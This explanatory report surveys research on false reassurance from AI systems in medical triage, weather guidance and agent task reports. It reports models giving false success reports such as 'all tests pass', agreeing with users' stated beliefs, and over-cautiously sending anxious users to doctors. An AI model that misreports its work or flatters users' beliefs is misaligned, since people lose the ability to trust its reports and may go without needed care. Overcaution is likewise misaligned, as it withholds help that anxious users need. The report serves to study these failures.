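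In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), the emergency doctor Vera Zúñiga used 1,200 invented cases to measure how assuming that missing facts are normal affects six medical risk scores. A program that made this assumption placed 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. Claude Opus 5.5, which could ask a simulated clinician for the missing facts, answered before it had enough information in 0.2% of cases. This rose to 2.7% when the clinician sometimes didn't know or gave a wrong answer.

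So a recent model can largely avoid the mistake when it has a list of the facts it needs and somebody to ask, but models have done much worse with less help. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on cases in which the known facts didn't settle the answer. GPT-5.2 recognized this 11% of the time with a plain prompt and 57% of the time when told to reason step by step. The researchers classified 125 errors that the models made under the step-by-step instruction, and in 102 of them the model had filled in a missing fact with a plausible value.

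A patient with a headache may not think to mention that it began suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated headache consultations with histories of varying completeness. According to the summary of the results in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), models indicated that they couldn't yet decide in 5.2% of consultations with a complete history. The rate rose to only 13.8% when the history contained a fifth of the information.

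Answering too soon doesn't always produce false reassurance. In Hua's test, the models asked for more information in only 19% of the answers where they should have, and in 33.5% when given the short instruction. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment, which at least leads to a check.

### Accepting the user's account

A model's answer may also follow the user's view of how serious the problem is. Ramaswamy's team tested this by adding a remark to half the prompts in which a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two levels of urgency, the tool's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 prompts with the remark and 8 of 240 without it. Most shifts were towards less urgent care.

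The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a statistical model that compares versions of the same case. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. Neither figure means that the tool missed that many times more emergencies. Only three of the 480 answers to borderline cases were less urgent than both levels that doctors accepted, so most shifts towards less urgent care stayed within the acceptable range. In the clear cases that needed prompt care, the remark had no detectable effect.

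A false statement of fact in a question can reduce a model's accuracy more than a dismissive remark can. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 10,932 items in which models' average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the researchers added a plausible medical falsehood to the question. The test measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the new errors were reassuring.

Models may also give too much weight to what the patient says first. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, showed six models a nurse-patient conversation in stages. The models picked out relevant facts from the later stages, but the probability they gave to the correct urgency level fell as the conversation went on. They mostly chose middle urgency levels, which would make them understate emergencies and overstate trivial complaints.

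### Training for warmth

Developers train chatbots partly on what people prefer, and people may prefer an assistant that is kind and agrees with them. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained several models to be warmer and found that this increased errors more when the user's message stated a belief. In their statistical model, the interaction between warmth training and a stated belief corresponds to about 25% higher odds of a wrong answer. Sivanathan and colleagues add that warm models are especially likely to affirm a mistaken belief when the user expresses distress.

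This mechanism pushes a model towards whatever the user already thinks, so a user who writes "I'm sure it's nothing" may get false reassurance, while one who writes "I'm sure it's cancer" may get a false alarm. Since most people expect to be healthy, agreeing with users probably produces more false reassurance than false alarms overall, but Ibrahim's experiment didn't test that. Warmth may also add to the harm by making people more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers, as it did in the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

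### Reports of finished work

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software, also give reassuring answers. "All tests pass" and "task complete" both imply that nothing more needs doing. Users are likely to miss false reports of this kind, just as they are likely to miss false all-clears about moles.

The triage figures can't be used to estimate how often these reports are false, because an agent can often establish the facts by running the tests, whereas a chatbot can't examine a patient. An agent's report can mislead because the agent didn't run the tests or because it passed tests that don't cover the fault. Running the tests would expose the first problem but not the second.

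Published rates of false success reports are hard to compare without knowing whether each is a share of the agent's failures or of its success reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, completes 900 and fails at 100. It reports every success correctly, but also reports 20 of the failures as successes. It has misreported 20% of its failures, but only 2.2% of its success reports (20 of 920) are false. If a better agent fails at only 20 tasks and also misreports 20% of its failures, 0.4% of its success reports (4 of 984) are false. The second agent's success reports are much safer to accept, although it is just as likely to misreport a failure.

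### Whether users can spot the wrong answers

People could protect themselves if wrong answers looked different from right ones. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested this in August on a small Apple model that runs on users' own devices. Of the 3,019 short, high-confidence answers they collected from the model, 72% were wrong. They then trained a program to tell right answers from wrong ones using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence.

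Given one right and one wrong answer, the program would pick the right one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The model's stated confidence was close to 99% whether its answer was right or wrong. For three other small models, the program's score ranged from 54% to 64%.

These models are far weaker than the leading chatbots, and the researchers didn't test people. Someone who knows the subject might notice that an answer makes no sense, which the program couldn't do. But the result fits the trivia experiment, in which people checked right and wrong answers about equally often. A user who checks only the answers that look doubtful may therefore do little better than one who picks answers to check at random. The checking rule, based on how likely and how serious a mistake would be, is a better guide. A user can also give the chatbot information it didn't have, such as whether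 the mole has changed.

Asking a second AI to judge the answer may not help much. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a test that withheld half of the user's last message, and some models still answered confidently. A panel of three people, including the author, found 23 of 50 answers inappropriate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judges, each approved 16 of those 23.

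Asking the same question several times works better, at least for small models. Pandey and colleagues had the Apple model answer each question five times and withheld the answer if the five disagreed too much. On factual questions, the share of correct answers rose from 43% to 83%, but the model answered only 28% of the questions. On questions with a false premise, such as those about things that don't exist, confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%.

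Asking the same question again can expose some false reassurances from larger models too. In the urology test, Claude was given three attempts at each case, and five of its answers, across three cases, missed an emergency. In at least two of those cases, another attempt must have given the right advice. A patient in one of those cases who asked three times in separate conversations would have seen the answers disagree and had a reason to call a doctor. If all three answers had said she could wait, she would have learned less, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

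## What should a reassuring answer say about what it could not establish?

An AI may say that nothing is wrong because it looked and found nothing, or because it couldn't look. Strands Agents' *Failure Communication Evaluator*, a guide for people who build AI agents, gives an example in which a flight search times out and the agent tells the customer that there are no flights on that route. This answer gets 0, the lowest possible score. An agent that admits it couldn't search because of a connection problem, and suggests trying again shortly, gets 0.75 out of 1.

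The difference matters because a check that never happened is no reason to worry less. In the earlier example of people with symptoms, an all-clear lowered the chance of disease from 20% to 2.7%. If the test never ran, the chance is still 20%, but a patient who gets the all-clear anyway may think her risk is about a seventh of what it is.

### An assistant that couldn't see the warnings

Kadharmoideen Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, built an assistant called Stormwise that advises people on preparing for severe weather. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, Fadurudeen compared it with a version that was given only the season and the current conditions. That version answered that there were no active alerts, although the US National Weather Service had issued two.

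*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tests how often this happens, using 69 cases built from real alerts recorded over four days in October and 32 from places with no alert. All the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 but varied what it could see and what instructions it had.

| What the model had | Implied calm during an alert | Raised some alarm when there was no alert |
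|---|---|---|
| Alerts, with Stormwise's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, with neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| No alerts, with neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 |
| No alerts, with an instruction to disclose this | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 |

The falsely reassuring answers described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat. Unlike the Tucson answer, none of the answers flatly denied that there was an alert.

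Telling the model to admit that it couldn't see alerts, and to point people to official sources, didn't detectably reduce false reassurance. The rate rose from 37.7% to 44.9%, which could easily be due to chance. The instruction did lead 12 of the 69 answers to disclose the limitation, compared with none without it. Fadurudeen counted answers that both disclosed the limitation and implied calm as disclosures, so the 44.9% may be too low.

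Giving the model the alerts removed the false reassurance, but it still needed instructions on how to interpret an empty list. With neutral instructions, it gave a severity above "none" in 28 of the 32 cases without an alert, although all but one of those 28 ratings were "minor". Fadurudeen then added a sentence telling it to state plainly that there were no active alerts and not to invent urgency, which cut the false alarms from 28 to 10.

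Stormwise also gives the model a separate label, "unsupported", for places outside the National Weather Service's coverage. A simpler system might have returned an empty list, which would look like good news.

This was a small study, and Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person who labelled the answers. In a first round of labelling, 9.1% of the full system's answers counted as false reassurance. Fadurudeen then wrote a more detailed set of categories, which reduced that figure to zero. Three of those answers still played down the alert and four dealt with the wrong hazard, but neither kind counts as false reassurance in the table. The recording computer was also asleep for 77% of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for tornadoes and flash floods.

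Giving the model the alerts probably helps, because the gap is so large. The result for the disclosure instruction is less certain and depends on the hand labels. An automated search for reassuring phrases, which showed false reassurance falling from 21.7% to 5.8% with the instruction, missed 53 of the 57 falsely reassuring answers that Fadurudeen found by reading them.

### Why the same kind of instruction worked elsewhere

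Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, had much more success with instructions. They gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed. An attachment might be missing, for example, or a program might have crashed before its tests finished. They counted how often each model reported success anyway under three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | False success reports | Invented details | Useful answers |
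|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also make no unsupported claims and disclose limitations | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in a four-part record | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The record had separate fields for the task's status, the evidence for that status, the limitation and the next action. Results with the plain instruction varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 5's false success reports fell from 34.0% to 3.0%, but Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3's fell only from 26.5% to 20.5%. With the record, every model's rate was 2% or lower.

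Most of the prompts behind the 22.8% put pressure on the model, so it is not an everyday error rate. In the first three models tested, false success reports were close to zero on neutral prompts and reached 85% on prompts that forced a choice. Someone who asks a chatbot "Is it cancer, yes or no?" is applying similar pressure. Every tool in the benchmark had failed, so the results don't show whether the record would make a model wrongly doubt work it had completed. A model with such doubts might withhold all-clears that people could safely have used.

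It isn't clear why instructions worked for Zhu's team and not for Fadurudeen. One difference is that Zhu's models saw an error message, while the weather model never received the alerts. This kind of difference had a large effect in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026). Six models treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. An instruction to check every result made no detectable difference for the two models that received it.

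An unnoticed failure can't be the whole explanation, though, because the disclosure instruction included the fact that the weather model couldn't see alerts. The content of the instructions may matter more. Zhu's team told models not to make claims they couldn't support, while Fadurudeen told the model to admit a limitation, which it could do while still describing a quiet day.

The form the weather model had to fill in may also have contributed. It required a severity from "none" to "extreme" and had no option for "unknown", so a model without the alerts had to guess. Zhu's record had a field for the limitation, but Zhu's team changed the wording, the rules and the layout at once, so they can't tell which change helped. Developers who want to avoid false reassurance could still sensibly start by giving the model a way to leave the conclusion open.

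*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient with a possible emergency would then hear less about the uncertainty than someone asking out of curiosity. This is a reason not to let the model decide when to mention doubt.

### How people respond to expressed doubt

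Even if an AI admits its doubts, people may not act on them. In an early medical test, *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but".

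People whose AI expressed doubt in the first person answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. Impersonal expressions of doubt had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. People with no AI answered 74.2% correctly, about the same as the first-person group, so the expressions of doubt mostly undid harm that the AI had caused.

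The researchers chose at random which answers would include phrases expressing doubt, so the phrases gave no clue about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people more cautious, which is useful when an AI is wrong half the time. If nearly all of its answers were right, as with all-clears for a rare disease, the same phrases would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

This experiment's evidence on checking is mixed. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the doubtful answers and 23.0% of the others, but logs of their link clicks showed no detectable difference.

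The exact wording of a caveat can greatly affect whether people check an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people decided whether to rely on an AI's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. Only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but 68% relied on one that began "I'm fairly sure it's", the same share as for "I would answer it's", which contains no explicit doubt. A chatbot that says it is "fairly sure" a mole is harmless may therefore not make its user any more careful.

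An answer can also mark the particular facts that may be wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 120 people used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. On the last pair, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong figure. The right car was chosen by 26% of people without highlighting, 53% when the tool highlighted doubtful figures in red, and 58% when it also highlighted reliable figures in green.

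The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask the same tool again. But asking again was a better check than it usually is, because the researchers had given the tool the correct figures for every question after the first.

Villavicencio and colleagues got worse results with a similar display. When they shaded each word of a medical answer according to the model's uncertainty, people agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without shading. When people saw a score for each step of the reasoning, they checked less, as described earlier, opening a link for 32% of answers instead of 56%. No version made people detectably more accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that Spatharioti's team had arranged for the wrong figures to be the uncertain ones, while the model in the medical experiment was often confident when it was wrong.

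Highlighting can mark a doubtful figure in an answer, but it can't mark a symptom the user never mentioned or an alert the model never saw. This limitation matters especially for all-clears. The answer has to state in words that this information is missing. Blanchard and colleagues say that telling people explicitly that no source data exist has changed how they behave, but doubt that a company's chatbot would volunteer such a statement.

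General warnings are a poor substitute for saying what an answer could not establish. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In a 500-person study, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a series of cards that described the risks of chatbots. The cards lowered people's trust in AI for health information, and cards written specifically about health lowered it further. But they didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew more about AI did gain confidence, while people who didn't enjoy analytical thinking lost some.

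Zhou's team collected only ratings, and people who trust an AI less don't necessarily act differently. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people did a writing task with an interface that linked each of an AI's claims to its evidence. They trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface, but there was no detectable difference in how much they relied on it.

None of these experiments compared doubt about good news with doubt about bad news, and the two could easily have different effects. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but this mole looks suspicious" still has a reason to see a doctor. If the answer is "I'm not sure, but this mole looks harmless", the reader has to decide whether the doubt justifies an appointment, and a reader hoping for good news may remember only that the mole looks harmless.

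### Safety-netting

General practitioners (GPs) face a similar problem whenever they send home a patient who is probably well. They deal with it by safety-netting, a term the British GP Roger Neighbour introduced in the 1980s. Neighbour suggested that doctors ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then.

Doctors now usually share the answers with the patient. They explain that the diagnosis is uncertain, how long the illness should last, which specific warning signs to look for, and how and when to get help. "Come back if it gets worse" is weak safety-netting, because the patient has to work out what "worse" means. She can act on "Come back if you still have the cough in three weeks, or straight away if you cough up blood."

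This advice adds a check to an all-clear that would otherwise have none. It gives the patient a way to discover a mistaken diagnosis before the mistake becomes obvious, though it doesn't make the first diagnosis more accurate. It may also help with motivated scepticism, because a patient who agrees in advance that three weeks of coughing is a reason to return will find it harder to explain the cough away.

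Evidence that safety-netting catches serious illness sooner is limited. Few of the patients GPs reassure turn out to be seriously ill, so a trial would have to be very large. Nick Francis and colleagues ran a smaller trial, published in 2009, in 61 practices in England and Wales. They trained some GPs to go through a booklet with the parents of children who had coughs, sore throats and similar infections. The booklet explained how long these illnesses usually last and which signs should worry a parent.

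Within two weeks, 12.9% of the children in the booklet group saw a doctor again, compared with 16.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest effect was on antibiotics, which doctors prescribed to 19.5% of the booklet group and 40.8% of the others. Parents who got the booklet were also less likely to say they would see a doctor about a similar illness in future. That is good if they had learned which illnesses are harmless, but the trial, with 558 children, was far too small to show whether any parents kept a child at home who needed a doctor.

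A GP's practice can also chase a missing test result or phone a patient who hasn't come back. Most conversations with a chatbot end without any follow-up, so the written advice has to make up for that.

### A better all-clear

Safety-netting and Zhu's four-part record both separate the conclusion from the evidence for it, and both end with something to do. Together they suggest five things to include in a reassuring answer. The right-hand column shows what these might be for the woman with the mole.

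| Part of the answer | Example |
|---|---|
| What the AI checked | One photograph, which shows an evenly coloured mole with a smooth edge |
| What it didn't or couldn't check | Whether the mole has changed, how it looks under magnification, and the tissue itself |
| What would change the answer | Any growth or change in the past few months, or a family history of melanoma |
| What to watch for | A change in size, shape or colour, or any bleeding or itching |
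| When to act, and how | See a doctor now if any of these has already happened, and otherwise as soon as one does |

The third part is useful because the woman may already know the missing fact. If her mole has grown since the summer, she can say so, and the chatbot can withdraw its all-clear in the same conversation.

The Tucson answer needs a bigger change, because the model hadn't checked the one thing that mattered. It told the user that there were no active alerts. With the same information, it could have written:

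> I can't see official weather alerts, so I don't know whether there is a flood warning for Tucson. I can see only the season and current conditions, which can't rule out a flash flood because rain falling miles away can fill a dry riverbed. I recommend checking the National Weather Service's alerts before you go out. If there is a warning, or if you see water rising, it's safest to move to higher ground immediately and not drive through the water.

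This version begins with the missing information, in case the user reads only one sentence. It also avoids calling the sky clear or the day calm. Those descriptions might be accurate, but they would imply an all-clear that the model had no grounds to give.

If the system had checked and found nothing, a much shorter answer would do: "The National Weather Service had no active alerts for Tucson at 3:10 p.m. New ones can appear within minutes, so check again before you leave." The source and time show the user that the system checked and how quickly the result will go out of date. A link to the alerts would let her repeat the check. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong.

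The rewritten Tucson answer is honest, but it is still worse than an answer from a system that can access the alerts. A developer who can connect the assistant to the missing information should do that first.

The evidence for the five parts is also indirect. Zhu's results suggest that a similar structure helps models report what they did more accurately, but the team didn't test how users respond to it. Villavicencio's results raise the concern that a long list of limitations could make an all-clear look so thorough that nobody follows it up. So if an answer has to be short, the instruction about when to act is the most important part to keep.

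### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The 2025 version asks them to express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences. It also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

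In its constitution for Claude, published in its current style in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid sounding more or less confident than it is. Anthropic also asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want and to be honest about what it did and didn't do.

Neither document seems to set a separate standard for reassuring answers. OpenAI ranks a confident false all-clear and a confident false alarm as equally bad, although the false alarm is much more likely to prompt a check that corrects it. The ranking also gives a model little reason to hedge an all-clear about something rare. In the earlier screening example, 8,910 of 8,920 all-clears were right, so a model that gave them all confidently would get the best outcome 99.9% of the time. OpenAI also asks for more care when the stakes are high, which is a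 reason to hedge, but a model has to weigh the two for itself.

Asking a model to match its confidence to its accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that 1% of moles are malignant, and a chatbot tells everyone it is 99% sure their mole is harmless without looking at any photographs. Its confidence would match its accuracy, but its users would have learned nothing about their own moles. Anthropic's request that Claude be honest about what it did and didn't do comes closer to what they need, because a chatbot that followed it would have to say that it hadn't looked at any photographs.

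## When should a reassuring answer carry a warning, and what does the warning cost?

A warning helps most when it appears only on the reassuring answers that are much more likely than the rest to be wrong. Putting the same warning on every reassuring answer is easy, but then a user can't tell from the warning whether her answer is one of the doubtful ones.

In the earlier invented screening example, a tool gives 8,920 all-clears, and 10 of them are wrong. Suppose the tool can also score how risky each all-clear is, and that 7 of the 10 wrong ones fall among the riskiest 5% (also an invented figure).

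| All-clears that carry a warning | Warnings | Misses among them | Warnings per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 8,920 | 10 | 892 |
| A random 5% | 446 | 0.5 on average | 892 |
| The riskiest 5% | 446 | 7 | 64 |

The universal warning covers every missed case but protects only the people who act on it. If a random 5% of users respond by seeing a doctor, they will make 446 appointments and find half a missed case on average. If everyone with a targeted warning sees a doctor, they will also make 446 appointments but find seven missed cases. If only half of them go, they will find three or four.

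Under the checking rule, checking the flagged all-clears is worthwhile if missing a case is more than 64 times as bad as doing a check, assuming the check never fails. For the all-clears as a whole, the threshold was about 890 times.

Of the flagged people, 1 in 64 has the disease, compared with 1 in 100 before anyone used the tool. Their "all-clear" should therefore leave them slightly more worried than before, so the tool would do better to call the result unclear than reassuring with a warning. The other 8,474 all-clears include only three misses, about 1 in 2,800.

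### A warning for radiologists

The closest field test of a targeted warning is PRAIM, the German breast screening study mentioned earlier. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 462,000 women screened at 12 sites. Radiologists used the AI for 260,739 of them.

A radiologist first read the mammogram without any marks from the AI. If she called it normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area. She then had to decide whether to keep or change her reading.

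The AI rated 3,959 mammograms (1.5%) as suspicious enough for an alert. The alert appeared in 2,233 cases, after a radiologist using the software had called the mammogram normal. Radiologists changed their reading in 1,077 of these cases, or 48%. The changed readings led to 541 women being called back for more tests, and 204 of them had breast cancer, or one for every 11 alerts shown. If the alert had appeared on every normal reading, radiologists would have seen it roughly 100 times as often.

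Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far when they write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and for more than half of the women only one of them used the AI. The other could have spotted some of the cancers without it. Also, 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread beyond the milk ducts and might never have become dangerous. Finding those may have led to some unnecessary treatment.

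Nobody yet knew what had happened to the women in the 1,156 cases where radiologists rejected the alert. Some of the women may have had cancer, which would mean the radiologists had rejected a correct warning. The researchers planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and they called back about the same share of women. Those figures are adjusted because radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for mammograms it had already tagged as normal. The tagging may also have affected their readings, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the alert.

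This warning was rare, appeared just as the radiologist made her decision, and showed her where to look. A chatbot's warning would lack these advantages. Timing seems to matter. Doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A radiologist can also respond to the alert by looking again, whereas the woman with the mole would have to book an appointment to check an answer she wants to believe. A warning that changed half of radiologists' readings could easily persuade far fewer patients.

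### Warnings that people stop heeding

Hospital software that warns about dangerous drug combinations gives some idea of how people treat frequent warnings. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

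An override can be appropriate, since the doctor may already know about the interaction and plan to monitor the patient. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Clinicians dismiss most of these alerts, but only five of the studies measured what happened to patients, so we don't know how much harm this does.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. By that estimate, the share of reminders a clinician accepts would be about a third as large at five reminders per visit as at two (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for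 the same patient.

However, when the clinic network introduced six new reminders, acceptance did not decline over the following months. Too many warnings at once, or the same one repeatedly, may therefore matter more than how long people have been seeing them. The study compared clinicians who may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance.

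A chatbot that ends every health answer with the same disclaimer creates this kind of repetition. Putting a warning on one in 20 reassuring answers would be much less repetitive, though most of those warnings would still be false alarms.

The evidence from outside hospitals is mixed. Operators in the alarm experiments responded more slowly after repeated false alarms. But Fadurudeen cites a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States which suggested that fears of a cry-wolf effect from weather warnings may be exaggerated. In another study he cites, a county's false alarm rate predicted how people responded to warnings, but not how many false alarms they thought there had been.

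It is also hard to tell from people's own reports whether a disclaimer works. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short advisory texts, some with a disclaimer and some without. They rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 out of 5 when it was in bold, and still at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer at all. One respondent said that a disclaimer had increased their confidence in the information because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

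### Answers that carry no warning

Targeted warnings can also make claims without a warning seem more accurate. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw six of the 12 false headlines labelled "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Compared with participants who saw no labels, they rated the labelled headlines as somewhat less accurate and the unlabelled headlines, including the six false ones, as somewhat more accurate.

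Pennycook and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that trusting unlabelled headlines more can be sound reasoning. If fact-checkers have labelled some of the false headlines, a headline with no label is more likely to be true. In the researchers' own experiment, 12 of the 18 unlabelled headlines were true (67%), compared with 12 of 24 when nothing was labelled (50%). So people had some reason for their extra confidence, but they also became more confident in the false headlines that had no label.

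The same is true of the screening example. A user whose all-clear carries no warning is safer, because her risk is 1 in 2,800 instead of 1 in 892. She would be wrong to conclude this if the risk score had failed to run or was not designed for her kind of problem, but she couldn't tell, because an all-clear that was never properly checked would also carry no warning.

A second experiment, in which 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, suggests a remedy. When some true headlines carried a "TRUE" label, people no longer treated the unlabelled ones as if someone had verified them, and the effect reversed slightly. An AI system could similarly mark the reassuring answers that have passed a second check, so that unmarked ones look unchecked. However, neither experiment recorded whether people checked a headline, and labels on health answers might work differently.

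### Doubt about correct answers

General warnings can make people reject correct answers. In Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 36 Estonian high school students solved eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. About half had first read a short text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The others had read only a general introduction.

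| | Short lesson | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Correct advice rejected | 37% | 19% |

The difference for wrong advice could easily be due to chance. The difference for correct advice was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few students. Across both kinds of advice, students who had read the lesson made the right choice about ChatGPT's advice 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the others.

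Like the "I'm not sure" phrases discussed earlier, this kind of general doubt would do much more harm with all-clears about a rare disease. If a warning changed people's responses to the 8,920 all-clears as much as the lesson changed the students' choices, they would reject about 1,580 more of the correct all-clears and, on average, less than one more of the 10 wrong ones. This isn't a forecast, because people probably wouldn't treat a medical answer like a puzzle.

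Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found a similar problem when they asked people to classify images with an AI's advice. People told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

Warnings have worked better in a task where people could easily see the AI's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. The AI was always wrong about one type of sample, with a 40/60 mix of colours. Students told nothing about its accuracy misdiagnosed 29% of these samples, while students told it was wrong 20% of the time misdiagnosed 13%. The difference was clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, after the uninformed students had started following the AI more.

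In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also helped. But in a third, people who were warned about the AI they used still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

These studies may have produced seemingly conflicting results because their participants differed in how easily they could check the advice. Vicente and Matute's participants could look at the cells and see the answer. Puppart and Aru's students had to solve a hard puzzle to check the advice, so many may have rejected it without checking. A person with a mole is in a similar position to the students, because she can't tell whether it is cancer by looking harder. A warning would have to direct her to someone who can find out.

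Vicente and Matute expected people to resist an AI more when it wrongly cleared a patient than when it raised a false alarm, because a false all-clear is more dangerous, but they found no significant difference. The patients were imaginary, so the participants had no personal reason to hope for an all-clear.

A longer or better lesson might do more than Puppart and Aru's. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI-literacy teaching improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task.

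### When caution does the harm

Checking again can be part of the problem for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who have intrusive fears and feel driven to repeat certain acts, which can include asking for reassurance. The relief is usually brief, and therapists try to help them stop asking. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that over-cautious health answers can harm these people and others with severe anxiety. Such answers may lead to unnecessary tests, or make someone so afraid of contamination that she avoids a clinic she needs to visit.

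The researchers wrote 21 questions based on the worries of two of them, who have or have had OCD, and asked three chatbots in August 2025. They judged that Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 52% of its answers, ChatGPT-5 in 19% and Qwen in none. One researcher labelled the answers, and a second person who labelled a sample often disagreed about some of the categories. The models are also old now, so the examples are more useful than the percentages.

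In one example, a user with chest pain explained that doctors had examined it more than 20 times, found it benign and advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini told the user to see a healthcare provider if worried. ChatGPT said the risk of an emergency was low and advised against going to the emergency department. It also suggested ways to manage anxiety and said what to do about new or severe symptoms.

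To the objection that too much caution does less harm overall than too little, Guo and colleagues reply that it is unfair to harm vulnerable people to keep everyone else safe. They also argue that a smarter system could avoid the choice, because the wording of a question often reveals anxiety, but this is less convincing without a test. Guo and colleagues measured only excessive caution, so we can't tell from their results whether the less cautious chatbots would also have missed more illness. In an earlier test by Hua and colleagues, a short safety instruction made chatbots miss less needed care but recommend more unneeded care, so there is a trade-off, at least for simple instructions.

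A large share of users may be anxious. Guo and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 30% and 50% of people who look up health questions online already have health anxiety. They also cite a study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking their symptoms online, while people with low anxiety felt relieved.

A system could try to serve both groups by responding to what is new in the conversation. The first time someone asks about a mole, it can give the all-clear and name the specific changes that should send her to a doctor. If she comes back because the mole has bled, it should reconsider. If she asks again an hour later with nothing new, it could remind her of the earlier answer and suggest help with the worry itself, without mentioning more dangers or offering to look again.

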